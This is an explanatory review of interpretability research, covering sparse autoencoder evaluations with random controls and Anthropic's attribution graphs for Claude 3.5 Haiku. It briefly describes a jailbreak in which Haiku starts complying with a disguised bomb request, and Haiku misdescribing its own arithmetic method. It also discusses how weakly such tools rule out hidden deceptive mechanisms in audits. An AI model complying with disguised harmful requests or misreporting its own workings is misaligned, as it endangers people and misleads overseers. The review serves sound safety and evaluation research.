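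The team made several untrained versions of each model. In one, they replaced every parameter with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained values. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the network. A further version was the model before training. They trained TopK autoencoders, the type OpenAI had used, on the activations of each version and drew 100 random features from each autoencoder. An open model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, then wrote descriptions of the features and judged them by fuzzing.

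Random networks scored relatively low at the smallest sizes, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who had found that such scores easily separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and on the largest Pythia model the results for the trained and random networks overlapped. This is a concern for anyone relying on these scores at the scale of GPT-4, although a trend that ends at 6.9 billion parameters is weak evidence about far larger models.

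In one control, scores did drop to about the level of guessing, as they should have, when the researchers gave each token a fresh random embedding every time it appeared. This helps explain the high scores elsewhere. Even in a random network, a given word normally enters as the same list of numbers each time, and the random layers preserve enough of that regularity for the dictionary to devote a feature to the word.

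The features that Heap and colleagues sampled from random networks fit this account. One was active on "Christian" in the name Hans Christian Andersen and in a remark about Christian leaders. Another was active on "Stark" in the names of a Mississippi town, a lighting company and a comic-book hero. A judge can easily predict where such features are active, so they score well, but they reveal nothing about what a language model has learned. The BERT study had found much the same with human readers.

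The result also weakens Anthropic's finding that random features from Claude 3 Sonnet were easier to describe than random neurons. Features from a dictionary trained on an untrained copy of Sonnet might also have been easier to describe than that copy's neurons, because a dictionary is built to isolate sparse patterns and text is full of them. Without that comparison, the features' advantage cannot be credited entirely to concepts that Sonnet learned.

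Heap and colleagues claimed only that the average score fails to show autoencoders finding anything extra in trained networks, not that they find nothing extra. Another measure in their data, how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, does show something extra. This spread is near zero for a feature tied to one word. In trained networks it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers handled more abstract ideas, while in random networks it stayed low.

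A plot of the two measures together for the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed that only the trained network had features that were active on many different words and still easy to describe. Interpretability researchers hope to find features like these. The usual average hides this difference between trained and random networks because it gives a single-word feature as much credit as an abstract one.

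### Scores from dictionaries with random parts

Heap's team randomised the network under study, whereas Korznikov and colleagues kept trained networks and randomised parts of the dictionary. Before that, they used artificial data, where they knew the right answer.

The researchers generated activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, the true features, with about 20 active at a time. They set every autoencoder to the true number of features and the true number of active ones, which researchers don't know for a real model. In the more realistic version, some features appeared in about one sample in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. Four types of autoencoder all reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones.

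TopK, OpenAI's type, did much better and recovered 43% of the true features. When all features were equally common, it found 99.9% of them, while the other three types found almost none. Anthropic's type was not among the four, but it reconstructed at least 65% of the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet, which is in the same range as the 71% here. A figure of that size can evidently occur whether a type finds nearly all the true features or hardly any.

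The artificial features switched on independently, unlike concepts in real text. Korznikov's team argues that a more realistic test would be harder. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again did best, and the other types recovered features poorly despite good reconstructions.

Real models have no answer key, so the team compared fully trained dictionaries with partly random ones. Each feature in a dictionary has a detector, which computes the feature's strength from the activations, and a direction, which the dictionary adds to the reconstruction in proportion to that strength. The three baselines restrict one or the other:

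- In the Frozen Decoder, the directions are random and stay fixed while the detectors learn.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the directions start out random and can move only a limited distance, to a cosine similarity of no less than 0.8 with their starting point (1 means an identical direction and 0 an unrelated one).
- In the Frozen Encoder, the detectors are random and fixed, and only the directions and the activation thresholds learn.

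The main results are close. Fully trained dictionaries scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the best baseline scored 0.87. Sparse probing picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive from negative reviews and measures its accuracy, with 0.5 for guessing. The trained dictionaries scored 0.72 and the best baseline 0.69. Causal editing tests whether researchers can change one fact in the model's internal state, for example by making it place Paris in Japan, without disturbing other facts, such as the language Parisians speak. On this test the baseline was slightly ahead, with 0.73 against 0.72.

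Each of these comparisons uses whichever baseline did best on that test. The full results for one type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, at layer 12 of Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, are more mixed:

| Test | Fully trained | Frozen Decoder | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

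No single baseline matched the trained dictionary on all three tests. Across all the models and layers tested, with three training runs of each dictionary, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines matched them overall. But the margins were mostly narrow, and a method that had found a model's real concepts should beat random directions by a wide margin.

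The Frozen Decoder and Soft-Frozen Decoder baselines are only partly random, because they learn their detectors freely. The detector alone determines on which text a feature is active, and the interpretability score depends only on that, so high scores for these baselines are less surprising than they sound. The baseline with random detectors is the real test of the score. It did far worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7, though that is still a lot for detectors that learned nothing but a threshold.

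The Soft-Frozen baseline can also learn a good deal about a concept even though its directions must stay near their random starts. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can reach 0.6 with a concept unrelated to that start, while unrelated directions in Gemma's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that any given concept has practically no chance of lying within reach of one of these directions, but they define "within reach" as a similarity of at least 0.8.

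This objection has a limit too, because the team also tried a stricter version with a minimum similarity of 0.95, which by the same arithmetic caps the lean towards a concept at about 0.31. Sparse probing fell to 0.64 and causal editing to 0.68, still not far below the trained dictionary's 0.72 on each. Scores on these tests seem to depend more on the detectors, or on the number of features, than on finding the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues note that among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with a concept such as "positive review" by chance.

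The team learned very little from causal editing in the other two places they looked, a later layer of Gemma and the middle of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Every dictionary there, trained or not, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. On Llama, one baseline that reproduced none of the variance still scored 0.485, while its trained counterpart reached only 0.527. Such a narrow gap between success and failure shows that the test is weak, so the tie reveals almost nothing about the dictionaries. This supports the team's description of their findings as a critique of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new autoencoder train the three baselines alongside it.

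### Features that miss their own concept

The interpretability score also largely misses cases where a feature stays inactive on text about its concept, as does Anthropic's 0-to-3 rating of labels. No random control would expose this gap.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it was active, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the feature. They left out written labels, so a bad label could not be mistaken for a bad feature. Their main test used a dictionary of a million features that Google had trained on Gemma 2 2B.

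Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) were active on a fifth or fewer. The abstract describes this as "many interpretable features", though most features did well. One known cause of low activity is absorption, in which a specific feature is active in place of a general one. For example, a feature for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because the dictionary has a separate feature for algebra.

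To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, human annotators compared new passages with a feature's original ones without knowing where each had come from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% of genuine activating passages. This is good evidence that poor imitation does not explain the failures.

The 6% probably describes the better-behaved features in the dictionary. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 features at random but kept only 2,061, dropping those that were active too rarely to supply 15 passages and those that went inactive when the passages were shortened. They noted that this filtering may favour simpler features. They also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, up to the largest they tested, which had a million features. GPT-4's dictionary is 16 times as large,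 and Gao's team did not run an equivalent test on it, though they did measure something loosely related, the recall of their word patterns in GPT-2.

Someone who wants to monitor a model can tolerate 6% of features being unreliable if they can tell which ones. They can't rely on a high interpretability score for this, since its correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24.

### How far the controls reach

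The four studies drew features at random, which the showcases had not done, but they did so on different models and with different comparisons.

| Study | Models | Type of autoencoder | Random sample of features | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 | TopK | 400 per dictionary, GPT-2 small only | Raw channels of the residual stream |
| Heap and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters | TopK | 100 per dictionary | Untrained networks |
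| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, ReLU, TopK | 200 per dictionary | Dictionaries with random parts |
| Tian and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU in the main test | 10,000, of which 2,061 kept | Genuine and mismatched passages |

Neither random-control study includes a frontier model. OpenAI released the GPT-2 dictionaries in full, but for GPT-4 it released only a feature viewer. GPT-4 itself is proprietary, so outsiders cannot train a dictionary on an untrained copy of it. Defenders of the large-model work can fairly object that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet may have many more abstract features than a model with a few billion parameters, so the gap between trained and random models would reappear. Heap's figures on the spread of activity across words make this somewhat plausible, but the interpretability scores themselves moved the other way as the models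 grew. Only the companies that own the frontier models could settle the question.

The random controls also weaken the evidence from averages more than the evidence from the best individual examples. Anthropic's code-error feature, for example, was active on a misspelling in program code but not in English prose. A feature tied to a single word, the kind that random networks mostly produced, could not make that distinction. Olah and Jermyn's defence of detailed qualitative evidence therefore holds up fairly well in these studies. Their critics had asked for numbers instead of selected examples, but an untrained network could also achieve the most convenient of those numbers.

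The question of frequency is therefore still open for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A useful estimate would need a random sample of features, a test with difficult counterexamples, a check for misses and the same procedure run on an untrained model. Each of these has been done separately on small open models.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested only standard autoencoders. They did not claim that their results would carry over to transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that imitates what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations. Anthropic's next large project, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, used transcoders.

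## Claude 3.5 Haiku: attribution graphs that gave insight on about a quarter of prompts

A dictionary of features lists concepts that a model may be using, but it does not show how the model gets from a question to an answer. On 27 March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed the method on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released five months earlier as its lightweight commercial model.

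Lindsey's team studied ten kinds of behaviour, from arithmetic to rhyming poems. They also reported that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". Templeton and colleagues had not estimated how often their method worked on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### From a prompt to a graph

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons and process the information at each token separately. Anthropic's method replaces these neurons with features that are easier to interpret.

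The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A transcoder takes what goes into an MLP layer and learns to predict what comes out. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The prediction for layer *ℓ* is therefore a sum over the features of all layers up to *ℓ*:

output of MLP *ℓ* ≈ Σ *a*ᵢ · *d*ᵢ(*ℓ*)

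Here *a*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i*, and *d*ᵢ(*ℓ*) is the direction it adds at layer *ℓ*. Training keeps few features active at once, as with a sparse autoencoder. The version Lindsey and colleagues used for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers.

To explain one token of Haiku's answer, the researchers build an attribution graph for that prompt:

1. They run Haiku on the prompt and record the active features, of which there are around a hundred per token.
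2. They add an error node wherever the features fail to reproduce the real MLP output. The error node holds the difference, so features and error nodes together reproduce Haiku's output on this prompt exactly.
3. They freeze the attention patterns. In other words, they record how much each token drew on each earlier token and treat those amounts as fixed.
4. They calculate how much each node contributed to each later feature and to the answer. With attention frozen, a contribution is the source's strength multiplied by a fixed weight, and contributions simply add up.
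5. They prune the graph, which means keeping only the nodes and connections that most influenced the answer.
6. They read the texts on which each remaining feature is active, label it, and group related features by hand into supernodes.

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 5 units from a Texas feature, 3 from a feature about capital cities, 1 from an error node and −1 from a fourth feature. Its strength before any threshold is 8, and a researcher can trace 7 of those units further back. The unit from the error node can't be traced, because error nodes have no inputs in the graph.

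The exact match in step 2 doesn't show that the dictionary is good, since error nodes would guarantee a match even for a useless dictionary by accounting for nearly all of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues also warn that the substitute can match Haiku's output while using different mechanisms, so the team then tests each graph by changing features inside the real model.

Researchers have a lot of discretion in how they prune and group the graphs. Pruning at the default settings removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains, but the remaining graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. For the published examples, Lindsey and colleagues pruned once more, tagging nodes that interested them to keep them in the graph. They call the final diagrams "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications", and they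 published an interactive version of the fuller graphs for readers who want to check them.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", at a probability of 98%. It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The question closely resembles the one about Kobe Bryant that Templeton and colleagues had put to Sonnet.

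The team sorted the graph's features into supernodes. Several features concerned Texas in different ways, including one that was active on text about the state's law and government. The researchers grouped these under "Texas" because their shared role in this prompt seemed to be representing the state. Another feature was active on landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers put it under "say Austin" because its strongest direct effect was to promote the word "Austin". Both decisions are reasonable, though another researcher could have sorted the landmark feature differently.

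In the resulting diagram, the "Dallas" features, with some help from the "state" features, activate "Texas". The "capital" features activate "say a capital", a group that makes the names of capital cities more likely outputs. "Texas" and "say a capital" then raise the probability of "Austin" both directly and through "say Austin". The diagram also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" directly to "say Austin", alongside the two-step route.

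To test the diagram, the researchers set one supernode at a time inside Haiku to a negative multiple of its normal strength. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" was largely unaffected, and Haiku's leading answers became the capitals of other states, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%).

They also took features from similar prompts about other places and put them in the place of "Texas" while Haiku processed the Dallas sentence.

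| City in the other prompt | Features that replaced "Texas" | Injection strength | Haiku's top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain these answers. The swaps are strong evidence that, on this prompt, Haiku represents the state in an intermediate step and that its answer depends on that step. Swapping in places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, which the researchers take as a sign that those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

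Some of the other agreement between graphs and interventions is less informative. The team's procedure holds the features up to a chosen layer at fixed values, so direct effects before that layer match the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and regard changes in Haiku's answers, which are not guaranteed to match, as the most important check. They also fixed the labels and supernodes before measuring any effects, and tried to run these tests only after choosing the case. The second precaution matters because choosing cases by which interventions worked would make any method look very reliable.

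### What the team said about its selection

Lindsey and colleagues were much more open about how they selected examples than earlier papers of this kind. They described the examples as success cases and existence proofs, and called them "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools. They said that even in those cases, their findings covered only a small fraction of what Haiku was doing. They suspected that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but did not claim it.

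Some of the wording still goes further than that. The introduction states that Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps internally. That is a claim about frequency, like Olah's "typical case" in 2020, and a set of chosen successes can't support it.

Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line, before Haiku had written any of the second. The researchers had expected Haiku to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line that ended in "a powerful habit".

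In a footnote, the researchers report finding features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the CLT may lack a feature for the planned word or that Haiku may not always plan. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations, and the footnote doesn't give the number of poems. Others have since looked for this kind of planning in small open models.

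One experiment on poems does report a success rate. The team injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried both words on every poem, that means 35 of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 56% to 81%. It is unclear how strictly they counted, since one of the lines shown with the successes ends in "hare" after an injection of "rabbit". The experiment measures how reliably an injected word steers a line, but not how often Haiku settles on a word in advance without intervention.

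The section on languages goes further because it also has a control. Haiku used overlapping features to find the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. To test whether such sharing was general, the researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese, then measured how many of the active features each paragraph shared with its translation. Unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages served as the baseline. Features in the middle layers were the least tied to one language, and Haiku shared more of them between languages than a smaller model did. This finding comes from a varied set of paragraphs, so it doesn't depend on the choice of the three prompts about "small".

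### What "a quarter" counts

The people who built the method also judged whether each graph gave satisfying insight. They published no criterion for this and wrote that the share was hard to quantify precisely. The Dallas graph would presumably count as satisfying, but a stricter reader might also require successful interventions or a limit on how much of the answer comes from error nodes. In the 2021 BERT study, two annotators who looked at the same sentences differed considerably in how readily they saw patterns. Nobody has reported a comparable check on attribution graphs for Haiku, such as asking a second group to judge the same set.

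"Satisfying" also mixes up how readable a graph is with how interesting it is. If Haiku's answer repeats a word from the prompt, the graph contains one connection from that word to the answer. The graph is correct as far as it goes, but the researchers count it as a failure because it explains nothing they wanted to know.

The team also did not report how many prompts it tried, which greatly affects the uncertainty. If the quarter means 5 of 20 prompts, the 95% interval is about 11% to 47%. If it means 50 of 200, the interval is about 20% to 31%. Someone planning to use the method would need to know whether to expect a useful graph for one prompt in nine or almost one in two.

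Even a count of 200 could be misleading if many of the prompts were similar. The Dallas study used Oakland, Savannah, Vancouver, Shanghai and Thessaloniki versions of the same sentence, and a method that works on one will probably work on most of them. If 200 prompts fell into 20 such families, and the method always succeeded or failed on a whole family, the confidence interval would be as wide as for 20 prompts.

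These intervals also assume that the researchers drew their prompts at random from some larger pool, but they didn't describe how they chose them. They reported that the method explains one output token at a time and had not been scaled to prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, roughly a short paragraph, which suggests that the pool held only short prompts. Many contracts and programs that people paste in are far longer, so the success rate on Haiku's everyday work was probably below a quarter. Much of what a model writes is more predictable than the puzzling prompts researchers look for and may be easier to explain, but a graph of a predictable word would rarely count as insight.

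### Why the other prompts failed

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists six situations in which the method gives no insight, without estimating how many of the failures each one causes:

- The answer depends on a long stretch of reasoning, with no single token on which it turns.
- The prompt is long.
- The model needs many internal steps, and the method loses information at each one.
- The prompt contains obscure names or obfuscated language.
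- The researcher wants to know why the model did *not* do something.
- The answer copies an earlier word.

Several of these result from freezing the attention patterns. A graph includes the information that moved from one token to another, but not the reason it came from that token. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model continues a pattern from earlier in the text. The main path in the graph goes straight from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, so it shows only that Haiku copied the name. Freezing the attention patterns removes the more interesting part, which is how Haiku found the right word to copy.

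Attribution graphs fail on multiple-choice questions for the same reason. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers B. The graph connects the letter B in the list of options to the letter B in the answer, but does not show how Haiku selected B.

This problem also affects one of the displayed successes, the study of opposites. The step from "small" to "large" seems to run through a change in where Haiku attends. The team had to draw that step as a dotted line and described it as a kind of counterexample to their own analysis. So a prompt can count towards the successful quarter even though its central step is missing.

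Error nodes cause a different kind of failure. A CLT can only reveal computation it has learned features for, and it is less likely to have them for rare names or oddly worded text. On such prompts error nodes dominate the graph, and because they have no inputs, the trace stops there. A graph that needed one of the London boroughs missing from Sonnet's dictionary would have failed the same way.

A graph can still be useful when a prompt's wording is obfuscated. One case study examines a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training, in which Haiku itself supplies the word "bomb" that the user has disguised. The team found competing groups of features for complying and refusing, and concluded that Haiku didn't recognise the request as harmful until it had already begun to comply. But they also state that it is generally difficult to explain why a model fails to refuse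 a harmful request, which a safety auditor would often want to know.

Attribution graphs can miss the role of inactive features because they start from the active ones. In the study of made-up answers, Haiku says that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but it apologises and declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an invented person. The Batkin graph contains "can't answer" features, which seem to be on by default for any question from a user. In the Jordan prompt, features for a familiar name and a known answer suppress them, leaving them inactive or weak. Someone with only the Jordan graph would have little reason to suspect that a default refusal existed. The team discovered the suppression by comparing the two prompts, and acknowledged that finding such a pair is generally inconvenient.

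Their interventions mostly supported this account. Strengthening the "known answer" features made Haiku assign Batkin a seemingly random sport, with chess among the options. But according to the graph, strengthening the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt should have produced a refusal, and it did not. Many of the effective interventions also needed strengths far above the features' normal level, and the researchers concluded that they had identified only part of the mechanism. They report that failed interventions like the one on the Jordan prompt were uncommon across the case studies, but give no count.

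### Tracing attention, July 2025

Four months later, Anthropic published a way to explain attention. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write that the earlier graphs were useless for many prompts because they lacked information about attention.

Attention layers consist of units called heads. At each token, a head gives every available token a score and draws more information from those with higher scores. The score depends on the residual stream at the token that receives the information (*q*), the residual stream at the token that might supply it (*k*) and a learned matrix *W*:

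score = *q*ᵀ *W* *k*

If a dictionary breaks down *q* and *k* into features, their product expands into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for a constant and for reconstruction errors. The researchers can then rank the pairs by size and read the largest ones. They also calculate how much each head contributed to each connection in the graph to find which heads to examine.

In the Aunt Sally prompt, some heads first carried the information that "Aunt" preceded "Sally" to the token "Sally". Other heads then carried "Sally" forward. These heads scored names highly in general, and gave extra weight to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers stopped them from using the "name of aunt or uncle" features for scoring, Haiku no longer repeated "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts.

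In the multiple-choice prompt, the important heads favoured tokens with "correct answer" features, especially when the context called for a choice between options. The team tested this by weakening those features on option B and adding them to A or C, and report that the results supported the mechanism. They also filled in the step missing from the study of opposites, finding that the heads that turned "small" into "large" depended partly on features for the idea of an opposite. Suppressing those features made Haiku offer French synonyms of "small" instead.

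All three prompts had appeared in the March work as cases where the graph missed the main step. They are better tests than newly chosen showcase examples because the team had already published them as unexplained, though the researchers could still have left out other March failures that stayed unexplained. The researchers also present new findings, such as one set of heads that responds when a statement is correct (a yellow banana) and another that responds when it isn't (a red one).

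The gains came with drawbacks. To make the calculation manageable, the team replaced the CLT with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer. As a result, connections through the MLP layers are no longer simple sums, and Kamath and colleagues accept that a graph may be hard to interpret or hold only for its prompt. The method also explains each token's score separately, although tokens compete for a head's attention. A researcher still has to look through the negative contributions by hand to find out why a head ignored a token.

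Error nodes also remain a problem, because better tracing of attention does not by itself add concepts missing from the dictionary. The new analysis explains why Haiku chose the option containing 1945, but error nodes obscured the inputs the researchers needed to find out how Haiku had identified 1945 as correct.

Kamath and colleagues report case studies but no new success rate, so the one-quarter figure still describes the method of March 2025. The rate may well have risen, given how many prompts the missing attention had spoiled, but the published numbers don't show whether it did. A small new test might not settle this. If the old method had succeeded on 5 of 20 prompts and the new one on 10 of a different 20, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap considerably, at about 11% to 47% and 30% to 70%. With 200 prompts for each method, the same rates would clearly differ.

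### Discovery as the test of a method

Lindsey and colleagues defend their use of qualitative evidence. They refer readers who want systematic evaluation to *Circuit Tracing*, but argue that case studies are "ultimately the best judge of a method's value", just as a microscope is judged by the discoveries it makes possible. They also consider such work essential in a field that is still looking for the right basic concepts. Olah and Jermyn had made a similar argument, and Olah is an author of both papers.

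The argument depends on whether the method produces discoveries the researchers would not otherwise have made. They believe it does, but they mention that they neither registered their hypotheses in advance nor ran a blinded comparison. The poems are their best evidence, because they began by looking for improvisation and instead found features for the planned word, a result that confirmation bias would not usually produce.

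Another example is the graph for 36 + 59, in which one path estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools, with a carried 1, so its own explanation of the mechanism was wrong. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in academic citations. In one of them, Haiku had to predict the year in which a journal published volume 36, which depends on the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding a 9 and a 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. If the researchers had only imagined the pattern, it would be unlikely to predict such a specific change.

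The defence works for its stated purpose of showing that the method can teach people something new about a model. It is much weaker as a basis for comparing the method with others, because a rival method could also produce ten fascinating case studies, and readers couldn't tell which one worked more often or took less effort. The team reports that an experienced reader can often spot the key mechanism in a graph within ten minutes, and that the overall picture usually becomes clear in one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. If three graphs in four lead nowhere, and each failure takes as long to recognise as a success takes to read, then each success takes four to eight hours.

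The defence is also of little use to a company that has to check a particular model before release, because the company can't ignore the three in four graphs that give no insight.

### What finding nothing would be worth

Lindsey and colleagues make this point themselves. They hope the method will eventually help auditors look for deception or hidden goals, but they caution against exaggerating how ready it is. If auditors used it in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe to use), finding no problem would justify only "a very modest update" towards the view that the model is safe, because they might have missed a problem.

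A rough calculation supports them. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism, that a graph of the right prompt would expose it a quarter of the time, and that graphs never raise false alarms. If the graph shows nothing alarming, the probability of a hidden mechanism falls from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%.

With a detection rate of 90%, the probability would fall to about 1%. The missing denominator matters little here, because the result would not be very reassuring at either end of the interval for 5 of 20 prompts. The probability would fall to 9.0% at a detection rate of 11%, the low end, and to 5.6% at 47%, the high end.

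Examining more prompts does not reliably solve the problem, because the failures described above are not independent. If they were, and each of ten prompts had a 25% chance of exposing the mechanism, the chance of missing it every time would be only about 6%, and finding nothing would lower the probability that it exists to roughly 0.6%. But if the CLT has no feature for the dangerous concept, the trace will run into error nodes on all ten prompts, and if the mechanism works by keeping some other feature inactive, all ten graphs will leave it out.

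## What Anthropic measured across whole sets of prompts

The systematic evaluation behind the Haiku case studies is in *Circuit Tracing*, where Ameisen and colleagues test attribution graphs on randomly drawn prompts. They took most of their measurements on the 18-layer research model instead of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also did not measure how often a graph taught somebody something, so the estimate of about a quarter does not come from a systematic measurement.

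| Measure | Result | Model | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 11.5%; 21.7% | 18-layer; Haiku | Average over layers |
| Active features per token | 88; 235 | 18-layer; Haiku | Average over tokens |
| Same next token as the real model | 50% | 18-layer | Random prompts, easy ones removed |
| Replacement and completeness scores | Averages shown as plots | 18-layer | 260 random prompts |
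| Predicted against measured effects of features | Correlation of 0.72 | Not named | 20 prompts |
| Agreement one layer after a change | Similarity of about 0.8 | 18-layer | No count in the main text |

### How closely the features imitate the model

Reconstruction error is the squared gap between what the MLP layers output and what the features predict, scaled so that 0% is a perfect match. The research model's largest dictionary had 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%. The dictionary for Haiku, the model in the case studies, was three times as large but had an error of 21.7%, nearly twice as high. Haiku also had more than two and a half times as many active features per token for a reader to go through.

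A stricter test replaces every MLP layer with the features and runs the substitute by itself, so errors in early layers carry into later ones. On the research model, the substitute's most likely next token matched the real model's in 50% of cases. Ameisen and colleagues drew the prompts at random from public text, then kept only those where the model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. This removed the easy tokens, on which almost any substitute would agree with the model.

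Attribution graphs avoid this drift by adding error nodes, so the useful question is how much of a graph's explanation runs through them.

### Replacement and completeness scores

To answer it, the team calculated how much each node influences the answer through every possible path. They took the size of each connection, ignoring whether it was positive or negative, and divided it by the total arriving at the same node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. If *A* is the table of these shares, the influence through paths of any length is

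*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. *A* covers direct connections, *A*² covers paths of two steps, and so on.

Suppose that a graph has three nodes besides the answer: a word from the prompt, a feature and an error node. The feature receives 3 units from the word and 1 from the error node, so its shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The answer receives 6 units from the feature, 2 from the word and −2 from the error node, so its shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Adding up the paths gives:

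- word: 0.2 directly, plus 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 through the feature, for a total of 0.65
- error node: 0.2 directly, plus 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 through the feature, for a total of 0.35

The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's words on the answer, here 0.65. The completeness score is the average share of input that comes from somewhere other than an error node, taken over all nodes that receive input, with more weight given to nodes with more influence. The answer has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 1, and the feature has a share of 0.75 and a weight of 0.6, so the completeness score is (0.8 + 0.45) / 1.6 ≈ 0.78.

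The completeness score gives partial credit for paths that include error nodes, and the replacement score does not. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at every step, completeness is 0.8 for a chain of any length, but replacement falls to about 0.51 after three steps. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Ordinary transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

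Part of that advantage probably comes from shorter chains. On another prompt, the average path from the words to the answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the ordinary ones. Shorter paths are easier to read, but the model itself may take more steps. For an analogy between Zagreb and Copenhagen, the ordinary transcoders' graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph left this out. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if the model does reinforce features this way, their preferred graph is wrong about the mechanism. A method can apparently raise its replacement score by leaving out steps the model takes.

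The 260 prompts are still a real improvement on the showcase examples. The team published a random handful of them with their graphs, including a sentence from a patent about optical fibres and a piece of dialogue ending in "Good luck", so readers can inspect graphs that nobody hand-picked. The team did not give the same averages for Haiku, but Haiku's higher reconstruction error suggests that its averages would be lower.

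### Why a complete graph can teach nothing

The graph for the Aunt Sally prompt shows only that Haiku copied the name. It could still score close to 1 on both measures, because hardly any of the path needs an error node. Leaving out the attention step doesn't lower a graph's scores, because the method never tries to explain that step.

Completeness also competes with readability. For a prompt that asks for the acronym of an invented organisation, the team pruned the same graph to four sizes:

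| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in the case studies are simpler still, and Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't score them. They argue that a good diagram leaves out necessary but boring parts, such as features for "this is a math problem" in a sum. That is sensible, but it means the scores describe something larger than the diagrams readers are asked to believe.

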